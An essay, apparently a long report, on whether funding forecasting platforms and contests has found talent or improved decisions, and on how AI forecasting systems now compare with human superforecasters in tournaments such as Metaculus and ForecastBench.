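Wildeford's win in the Astral Codex Ten contest illustrates the problem, since he was already well known. His earlier forecasts may have helped his career, but that win can't have launched it. The people who came second to fifth may be more informative. Scott Alexander didn't know any of them, and he offered to profile them or promote their work. If one of them gets a job in AI as a result, the contest will have found someone Alexander had overlooked.

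Lifland is an awkward example for a different reason. Forecasting may well have got him noticed, but he left it because he thought he could do something better. He wrote in a comment on Abramovitch's essay that he is now more excited about work like *AI 2027*, where the value comes from deep thinking and new frameworks, than about asking a crowd for probabilities. He still expects scored forecasts to become more useful as advanced AI gets closer.

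The best example is a lawyer who said he could never have got involved with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, if he hadn't been one of the best forecasters on Metaculus. He named the report he had written there with a colleague, which identifies him as Yann Rivière. The report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), uses past industries, factory construction times and the supply of components to estimate how many robots companies could make.

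The sceptic objected that Rivière had used a forecasting record to get a job making forecasts, which doesn't show that forecasters succeed at anything else. Rivière replied that most of the work was research and data collection. *Where Autonomy Works*, an earlier report (Rivière and Denain, 2026), supports him, because it assesses how reliably, quickly and cheaply robots can already do particular tasks in factories and homes, rather than forecasting future abilities. We have only Rivière's word for how he got the job, but he is well placed to know, and few lawyers become robotics researchers.

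Rivière also mentioned that Bridgewater's forecasting contest had apparently attracted students from universities where the firm doesn't usually look for interns. That would be an advantage over sorting applicants by their CVs. However, he didn't know how much weight Bridgewater gave to the forecasts. Interns hired by a hedge fund also don't help people working on AI risk unless those interns later move into that field.

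### How to separate selection from cause

Forecasting could help someone succeed by improving her judgment or by getting her noticed. Abramovitch thinks his own judgment was no better when he stopped forecasting than when he began. The talent defence requires only that forecasting gets people noticed. To test it, researchers would have to estimate how the same people would have fared without their forecasting records.

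The easiest thing to check is whether a forecaster had a good job in the field before she had a good forecasting record. If she did, the record didn't get her the job. Researchers could also ask employers how they first heard of each forecaster and whether they would have interviewed her without the record.

A better method would compare people just above and just below the arbitrary cut-offs that recruiters already apply, such as the top-50 ranking on Metaculus that RAND accepts. People ranked 45th and 55th are probably about equally good, but only the first can claim a top-50 ranking. Suppose that three years later 20% of the people just above such a cut-off work on AI, compared with 15% of those just below it. For every 100 people just above the cut-off, the ranking would have caused about 5 of the 20 to work on AI, and the other 15 would have done so anyway.

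To distinguish a gap of 5 percentage points from chance, researchers would need about 440 people on each side of the cut-off. A single contest has far fewer than that within a few places of its cut-off, so they would have to combine many contests over several years.

A funder could get a quicker answer with a lottery. It could find 200 people who forecast well but have no connections in AI, choose half at random, and introduce them to organisations that are hiring. If 20 of those introduced got jobs and only 2 of the others did, the introductions would have caused about 18 hires. The lottery would test something a funder could pay for, and it would probably cost much less than another platform.

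### What did each recruit cost?

Ben Shindel, a Manifold user who wrote a long reply to Abramovitch, said forecasting had been very good at getting clear thinkers noticed and into good roles. Abramovitch replied that fewer than 25 previously unknown people have roles because of their forecasting. When Shindel said 25 was a lot, Abramovitch called that figure generous and said 5 to 10 was fairer. Neither of them listed names, so these figures are guesses.

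The spending figures are not much more certain. Shindel estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $50 million in forecasting grants over close to a decade. He calculates this as $10 million a year, but it is closer to $5 million. Another commenter put the figure for 2025 alone at $15.9 million, so the grants seem to have grown quickly in recent years. Dividing estimated spending by the estimated number of people gives a rough cost per recruit.

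| Spending | 25 people | 10 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $4 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The lower row is probably closer to the truth, because the $50 million came from one funder, while the 5 to 25 people include anyone whose forecasting got them a job, even if another funder paid for the platform they used.

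MATS, a programme designed to train people for careers in AI safety, seems to do much better. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS was a student side project when Coefficient gave it a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and its first group had five fellows. It now runs several groups a year of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. At that rate, one group of 100 produces about 80 people who work in the field. At $2 million each, the lowest figure in the table, they would have cost $160 million, slightly more than Coefficient gave to all technical AI safety work in 2025.

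MATS also has a selection problem, because it admits only 4–7% of applicants, and many of those it admits would presumably have found such work without it. But even if it made the difference for only one in ten of those 80 people, a single group would yield eight extra recruits, about as many as Abramovitch credits to all of the movement's spending on forecasting.

A price of $2 million isn't absurd for an exceptional person, though $20 million is much harder to defend. According to the same letter, some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company. If one of them would never have entered the field without a forecasting contest, a donor might gladly pay $2 million.

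However, all these figures overstate the cost of recruitment if the money also bought other useful things. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* reproduces the funder's description of two grants worth $6.3 million over three years. The money was for developing a new forecasting platform and testing different techniques, in order to improve public policy and reduce existential risk. Finding people to hire was not among the stated aims, so it would be unfair to charge the whole sum to recruitment. A fairer calculation is:

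cost per recruit = (spending − value of the forecasts, research and platforms) / (people placed × share who would not have got there anyway)

Suppose donors spent $100 million and ten people got jobs, five of whom would have got them anyway. If the forecasts, research and platforms were worth $60 million, the other $40 million paid for five extra recruits, at $8 million each. If those products were worth $100 million or more, the recruits were free. If they were worth nothing, each extra recruit cost $20 million.

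This sum leaves out the forecasters' own time, which Abramovitch describes as thousands of person-years. At $50,000 each, 2,000 person-years would be worth another $100 million, although people spent much of that time forecasting for fun and might otherwise have spent it on a different game.

Shindel came to effective altruism through competitive forecasting, and he guesses that forecasting has also led a few dozen people to pledge part of their income to charity. He knows of at least one. If 30 people each gave $10,000 a year for 30 years, they would give $9 million, which is much less than the movement has spent on forecasting.

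For a donor deciding what to fund next, the average cost per recruit so far matters less than the cost of the next one. The platforms already exist, and student contests run on them with prizes of $10,000 to $30,000. If a $30,000 contest had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of producing one good hire whom nobody would otherwise have found, the prizes would cost $600,000 per recruit, plus the organisers' time. So someone could agree that spending the last $100 million was a poor way to find people and still want to pay for a few more contests.

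### Have the forecasts improved any decisions?

Rosenberg replies to Abramovitch that much of the benefit is confidential. By his account, the Forecasting Research Institute has influenced AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable. It has also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies. Major newspapers and reports for policymakers, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, cite its work.

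He gives one example of a decision he can discuss publicly. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects did not depend much on those scores. Coefficient told the institute that these findings had helped persuade it to invite proposals for better benchmarks. In this case, forecasts affected how a funder spent its money. But Coefficient also funds the institute, so the example doesn't show that forecasts can persuade people outside the small group already committed to them.

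Abramovitch replied that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. He offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and look at the private cases. He also suggested the institute estimate how much money each decision involved and how much more likely its forecasts had made the change. Rosenberg says the institute already shares its case studies with its funders and has them assess the benefits. A funder could go further by paying an independent reviewer to read the confidential cases and publish only the ratings. Those ratings would be far more convincing than either side's general impression.

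Forecasts can also make decisions worse. One critic argued that the institute's advice might have weakened AI companies' policies, because its superforecasters gave such low estimates of extinction risk. Rosenberg answered that the work has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists broadly agree. That answers the critic's worry, but a list of clients still wouldn't show whether their decisions improved.

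Abramovitch thought one of the two best replies came from Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of the results of social science studies. Vivalt is confident that organisations spending more than $100 billion a year between them are interested in forecasts, but expects the vast majority to do nothing substantive with them. Forecasts would be worth $10 million a year if they improved the use of that money by 0.01%, but only $1 million if they improved it by 0.001%. Nobody can tell these percentages apart by intuition, so Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a tiny fraction by a huge sum. Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would be better evidence than either side has now.

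The other reply that impressed Abramovitch came from Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka used prediction markets on nuclear war to decide when people should evacuate Lighthaven, a conference venue, and how many emergency supplies to keep there. He also built a website that would text subscribers if the markets' probability of a nuclear launch rose above 90%. Abramovitch had asked for specific decisions like these that depended on a probability. He called them interesting but didn't change his mind, and they are small compared with $100 million.

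The Swift Centre replied that most of its income comes from organisations that pay for help with their decisions, correcting Abramovitch's claim that it had received millions of dollars for research and teaching. Its representative agreed with him that forecasting has probably received too much funding, and said the vast majority went to the wrong things, namely platforms and research. The centre has worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. In its view, donors never funded this kind of work, then concluded from the lack of results that forecasting was useless.

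The founder of a company that has run internal forecasting for businesses and governments since 2006 gave a similar diagnosis. The founder's two firms have worked with more than 150 organisations. Those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because senior managers ignored the results, and none did so because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on an unwelcome forecast would have required a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, also counts the weak connection to real decisions among the biggest problems with forecasting and prediction markets.

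This supports Abramovitch's claim that forecasts have changed few decisions, and it is a reason to expect that more accurate forecasts would not help much. It is less clear that paying to persuade managers would do better. Abramovitch compares this plan to a start-up blaming its marketing when its product isn't selling, and notes that people adopted AI chatbots very quickly without much persuasion. Another commenter replied that seatbelts and childproof medicine caps were clearly useful and still needed a long campaign. That comparison works only if the benefit is already proven, and the benefit of forecasting advice is not. A funder could pay for a few trial projects in which a decision-maker agrees in advance what to do if a probability passes a given level. If nobody will agree to this, that would be useful to know before spending more.

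Shindel agrees that spending tens of millions more would probably bring a poor return, but thinks the early money that got Metaculus and Manifold started was extremely well spent. He compares the two sites to Wikipedia, as free sources of information for the public. He says tens of thousands of people look up probabilities on them each day, and hundreds of thousands have made slightly better decisions as a result. He also thinks public odds make it harder for people to keep telling lies.

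Abramovitch replies that Shindel has no proof that decisions improved. He estimates that Manifold received about $6 million, or $6,000 for each daily active user, which implies about 1,000 users. A donor can save a child's life by giving about $5,000 to a malaria charity. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Manifold, because many more people may read a market's price than log in to trade, and some of the $6 million was an investment that could in principle earn a return. But Manifold would need a much larger audience, or much more valuable information, to do as much good per dollar as the charity.

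The examples in this discussion are weak evidence for supporters' frequent claim that prediction markets have made public debate saner. One commenter recalled that prominent news organisations gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning the US presidency in 2016, and credited markets with the more reasonable figures those organisations publish now. Another found that on the night before the election, the *Huffington Post* gave her 98%, the *New York Times* 84% and Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight 68%. Two market-based sources had given her 83% and 91% in October. The best of these forecasts came from Silver's statistical model. One of the markets capped stakes at $850 per person, so today's larger markets might have done better, but nobody can show this.

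A third commenter initially thought it about 70% likely that prediction markets influenced the Democrats' decision to replace Joe Biden with Kamala Harris in 2024. The commenter lowered the estimate to about 42% after hearing about a book on the events, in which the key people followed polls and seemed unaware of the markets.

### What Coefficient Giving closed and what it still funds

Coefficient's forecasting fund, the main one Abramovitch attacked in his essay, had already closed by the time he published it. Coefficient had made forecasting an official grantmaking area only about two years earlier. Benjamin Tereick, who led the work, announced in 2024 that it had two full-time staff.

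On 25 February 2026, Coefficient Giving first announced publicly that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, in a note added to its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. It had planned to spend $8–10 million on the proposals, but wrote that it expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. It now lists the fund as inactive from 30 March.

Coefficient gave no reason in either notice, so the closure is not evidence that it agreed with Abramovitch. It gave away more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, so it wasn't short of money. But its request for proposals shows that it shared one of his concerns. It wanted forecasts that would help someone decide what to do, and warned that a rise in a candidate's chance of winning an election from 45% to 60% might have no clear policy implications for most people.

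Coefficient says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. According to *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, Coefficient will consider funding fellowships, internships and courses on subjects including forecasting, so a scheme to train forecasters could still apply. Another donor, EA Funds, lists forecasting among the fields its new fund will support, alongside the fund's main work on AI safety and governance (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

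Abramovitch was pleased that the Forecasting Fund had closed, but still expected Coefficient to give at least $5 million to forecasting in 2026 or 2027. Another critic thought the closure would make forecasting grants more useful, because Coefficient would presumably judge them by the same standards as other grants from whichever fund paid for them. A scheme to find people who are good at forecasting AI would then have to look better than other uses of the same AI safety money, including training programmes that can already show where their graduates work.

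## What is left for human forecasters as AI systems catch up?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months, at a tiny fraction of the cost. People still decide what to ask and how to act on the answers, but there is little evidence that human input makes a good AI system's forecasts more accurate. Almost nobody has tested AI forecasters on events decades away, which an organisation worried about advanced AI would most like help forecasting.

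### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model run by a program, known as a scaffold or harness, that guides it through the research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (extra copies of the model) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it produced an estimate of 7% with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way.

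Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, according to Hindustan Times. At $10,000 each, 1,000 human forecasts would cost $10 million, compared with $8,000 for the same number from the AI system. A charity could therefore use the AI system to check every major assumption in a plan, which it would never pay people to do.

Cassi AI's system led ForecastBench's main leaderboard in July. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how it works:

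1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. It collects recent documents and discards irrelevant or outdated ones.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Combining forecasts helps most when their errors differ. If the errors of n equally good forecasts have variance s² and a correlation of r with each other, then:

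variance of the average's error = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance by only 9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 45% if the correlation is 0.5. Running one model ten times may therefore help much less than combining models from different companies. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster with unusual errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats the others, and that discussion between models improves accuracy when the models differ but not when they are the same.

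Developers can also have AI systems practise on questions that have already resolved. They give a system only the information available before an event, score its forecast, change the instructions or retrain the model, and try again. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they remember. But these tests are easy to spoil, because a search may return an article written after the event, or the model may have learned the outcome in training, so live tournaments are more convincing.

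Specialised systems may not keep their lead for long. In the autumn, Astral Codex Ten estimated that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind them.

### Results from the Metaculus Cup

Each season's Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions and is open to people and bots. Forecasts score higher the closer they are to the right answer and the longer they stay close to it. In the spring of 2026, humans took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third. While the summer contest was under way, Astral Codex Ten noted that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning it. A bot won in September, and other AIs came second and fifth. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

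The summer result shows that AI can beat a large field of keen volunteers, but not that it can beat the best people in the world, who may not have entered for a share of $5,000. The scoring also suits bots, which can check the news every day without getting bored. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Only two of the spring's ten best humans, and only two of its leading bots, were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

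### Results against professional forecasters

Metaculus makes a more careful comparison in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. It ranks bots on one set of questions, puts the best ten in a team, and compares that team with ten Pro Forecasters on a different set. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / Pro team's probability for what happened)

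The table uses results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column shows what each score would mean on a question where the Pros gave the correct answer a 60% chance.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
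| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The Pros' lead in the last two seasons was too small to distinguish from chance, but the results don't prove that the teams are equal. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a spring comparison on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If scores varied as much in the summer, Metaculus would need almost 19,000 questions to show that a gap of 0.26 was real.

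Individual Pros still look stronger than individual bots. In the summer, they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. However, the spring rules let each Pro see and discuss the forecasts of nine excellent colleagues. Pros also had three days per question, while each bot had an hour and a half. Pros may also have had help from AI, since top forecasters now commonly use it for research.

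More bots did not make a better team. In the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. An organiser has to select good bots for the same reason that the Good Judgment Project selected good people.

### What ForecastBench measures

ForecastBench compares current AI systems' forecasts with those that 39 superforecasters made once, in July 2024. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The AI systems and the superforecasters have mostly answered different questions, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty.

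In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026, it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute warned that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time.

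Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on teamwork and updating. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. *Not So Fast* also cites the Pros' "large margin" over bots at Metaculus, but the newer FutureEval results have superseded that evidence.

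Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters each market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much this matters. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the adjusted score for a market question is:

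forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the due date

The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market averaged 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. ForecastBench converts these scores into an index on which higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50 points.

| Forecaster | Index in August 2026 |
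|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None demonstrably beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Most AI entrants would have done better by copying the market price. But copying can't explain Cassi's position, and the superforecasters also saw the prices.

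Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. In September 2025 they were certain of a cut when the market probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but a market price of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.013, so one such success is little evidence of skill.

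The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If the superforecasters again work alone and forecast only once, the round will update the human score but won't test what a good human team can do.

### Is there a limit just above the best humans?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly those working in teams with simple software. They think much of the error in such forecasts comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

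The newest results are consistent with their prediction. AI has beaten many individual volunteers but has only matched a team of professionals. FutureEval also covers many subjects besides geopolitics. However, a system on its way to far surpassing humans would also match them at some point, and the bots' improvement between spring and summer was too small to tell whether progress is slowing.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, given everything a forecaster could find out. Someone who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for someone who says 60%. Even a perfect AI could improve on the second person's expected score by less than 5%.

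But the limit depends on what forecasters can find out. Suppose some obscure documents would show that the event's chance is really either 95% or 45%, with each equally likely. A forecaster who reads them can expect a score of about 0.30, well below the supposed limit of 0.42. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says its system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. How much such reading improves forecasts depends on how often documents that people have no time to read contain useful evidence.

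The computer scientist Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting accuracy is close to its limit. In a study he co-wrote in 2010, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On the study's measure, the market's advantage in sport was half the gain from knowing the teams' win–loss records instead of only which team was at home. Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans.

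Ordinary forecasters left room for improvement. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. That doesn't show how much better than superforecasters a forecaster could be.

### Do people improve an AI's forecasts?

To show that people still add accuracy, a trial must compare a mixed team of people and AI with AI working alone, but many trials compare mixed teams with people working alone. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes SAGE, a system from an earlier IARPA competition that combined people's forecasts with statistical ones and beat a human-only group. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave people a language model as an assistant, and their forecasts improved even when the researchers had designed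 the assistant to be overconfident. Neither trial shows whether people make AI forecasts more accurate.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined the rankings of the best human and the best model in a tournament on the prospects of new businesses. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with what happened, lower than the model achieved alone. By contrast, *AIA Forecaster* did not beat prices on active markets by itself, but a mixture of its forecasts and the prices did. So market prices, which partly reflect human judgment, contained information that the AI lacked.

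Statistics can explain both results. Suppose an organiser gives the AI and the human whatever weights make the combined forecast most accurate. The human deserves some weight only if:

correlation between their errors < AI's typical error / human's typical error

If an AI is typically wrong by 8 percentage points and a human forecaster by 10, adding her forecast to a weighted average helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8, the ratio of the two error sizes. At a correlation of 0.5, the best average gives her forecast 29% of the weight and cuts the typical error to about 7.6 points. If she reads the AI's answer first and the correlation rises to 0.9, her forecast adds nothing. An organisation that wants to combine forecasts should therefore collect the human ones before showing anyone the AI's.

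People and AI might do better by working through a question together. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) tested this with 30 Polymarket questions. Teams of three worked with or without a language model, and each person then forecast individually. Ming afterwards grouped the AI users by how they had worked with the model. The table converts the scores to the 0-to-2 Brier scale.

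| Way of forecasting | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.294 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.208 |
| Used AI to check their own first guess | 9 | 0.634 |
| Reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.076 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.110 |
| Market price | – | 0.070 |

People who used AI to check a first guess did worse than someone who always said 50%, perhaps because they used it to confirm what they already believed. Those who reasoned with the model did better than any of the four models alone, though slightly worse than the market. They tended to be more curious, more willing to admit they might be wrong and better at seeing other perspectives. Among all the people who used AI, intelligence scores did not predict accuracy.

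This is the most hopeful result for human forecasters, but it comes from a pilot study. The best group had only nine people, and teammates answered the same questions, so their results were not independent. The group's advantage over the average AI forecast was also not quite statistically significant. So far, there is some evidence that a few people can improve on an AI's forecast, and rather more evidence that a careless user can make it worse. Ming plans a larger trial that would, where possible, assign people to different ways of working.

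### What else can people do?

**Choosing and wording questions.** Alexander's superforecaster gave a range because the question was ambiguous. "Half as many colds" might mean half the number of infections or half the number of people who catch one. Only the person who wants the forecast can say which matters, but an AI can help her find the ambiguity. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting firm Mantic says the most advanced models can already write their own questions. Good Judgment gets its topics from decision-makers but also uses AI to help generate questions. People clearly make forecasts more relevant, but neither company has shown that human wording makes forecasts more accurate.

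**Building new models of a situation.** Decision-makers often ask conditional questions, such as what would happen if they chose a particular policy. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the autumn of 2026, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, though a new test was under way. AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year earlier. Together, these are the best evidence that humans still have an advantage in accuracy.

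Causal questions are even harder. If a recession makes voters elect the Democrats, a forecast of the economy after a Democratic victory will look bad even if the party's policies are good. An AI could estimate outcomes separately for many combinations of other factors, such as whether there is a recession. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. These tests would expose systems that can't tell correlation from causation, though success in a game wouldn't prove that a system understands real policy.

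**Judging unfamiliar and distant events.** Yann Rivière, who now forecasts for Mantic, believes that people still have an edge over AI on questions about events years away, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously. Even good short-range forecasters may have the wrong habits for such questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that expecting things to change slowly works well over months but may fail over decades. AI forecasters can have the same habit. The standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots tells them to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

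People can improve an AI system's accuracy by catching its mistakes, even if they aren't better forecasters than the AI. Bots in Metaculus' tournaments have sometimes mistaken an open question for one that had already resolved and given a near-certain answer. One bot lost 80 points on one question because of an error in units. Attention to detail may matter more for this job than an excellent forecasting record.

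**Persuading decision-makers.** AI systems can explain their reasons and answer follow-up questions cheaply, which may make their forecasts easier to use. Alexander thinks people may also find an exact probability more believable from a machine. But he doubts that this will change politics much, because many people already ignore what chatbots could tell them. A minister's trusted human adviser may still be valuable, but more for her influence and her knowledge of the minister's problem than for the accuracy of her forecasts.

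### Can open contests still find talented people?

Automated traders make profits an even worse guide to a person's judgment. The Preseen developer who turned $35 into almost $2 million on Kalshi told Alexander he couldn't repeat it, because his AI had already taken the easy money and others were now competing for the rest. His co-founder expects AI to dominate Kalshi and Polymarket soon. If that happens, a talented newcomer without an AI system may lose money and look unskilled.

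Online tournaments have a similar problem. At $8 a question, an entrant could buy forecasts for all 50 questions in a Metaculus Cup for $400, or for a 21-question student contest for $168. Her score would then reflect the quality of the forecasts she bought. Organisers can ask entrants not to use AI, but they can hardly enforce this when people forecast from home over several months. They can enforce it at supervised events like OPTIC's, but a few hours of forecasting without AI is a poor test of how someone would work with it in a job.

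An organiser could instead give everyone the same AI forecast and measure how much each person improves it:

value added = AI's Brier score − person's Brier score

This would test a skill that employers still need, but it would take a lot of questions. Suppose a good forecaster improves the AI's average score by 0.01, and the difference between their scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.1. By the same calculation as for two human forecasters, it would take about 384 questions to show that the improvement was real. Organisers can't ask that many in a one-season contest, so they would have to combine records over years or rely more on written reasoning.

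Contests that allow bots can still find people who are good at building them. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the summer Cup's winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In the spring FutureEval tournament, hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots. An AI safety organisation might find such people more useful than traditional superforecasters, but the contest tests their engineering much more than their own judgment about AI.

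Alexander expects prediction markets to remain useful as a neutral way to settle disagreements between AI systems, with hundreds of systems betting on each question. These markets would still give people probabilities, but recruiters looking for human forecasters would learn little from them beyond who owns the systems.

### Should people trust AI forecasts about AI?

AI forecasters seem to share superforecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten, but AI has since solved one.

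Experts disagree about whether such misses, like the superforecasters' earlier ones, reflect one large mistake about a single period or the habit of starting with historical frequencies. A single mistake may not affect later forecasts, but if the habit is to blame, forecasters will keep making the same error, and averaging several AI systems that share the habit won't help.

A prompt can't easily correct for this. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that if a user asks an AI to assume the views of people who expect very fast progress, it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what those views imply. A user could instead ask what would happen if superintelligence arrived by 2030, but answering that requires conditional forecasting, which is one of AI's weaker skills.

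AI forecasters also raise a conflict of interest, because most run on models made by the companies whose products and policies they may be used to judge. Alexander suggests that a company or government could deliberately bias a system, or that the training data could bias it by accident. Using models from several companies would reduce the risk of deliberate bias more than accidental bias, since the models learn from much of the same text.

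An organisation could reasonably use AI systems' forecasts of next year's benchmark results or AI laws, provided it separately tracks their accuracy on questions about AI. For longer-term questions, the systems' arguments are probably more useful than their numbers, though people are already asking for the numbers. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Richard Hanania and a Metaculus employee ask the company's Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

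Users may also reject forecasts for bad reasons. Alexander asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement has put a lot of money and effort into. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's 2.2%. He decided that AI forecasters are probably not good at this kind of question, but admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.
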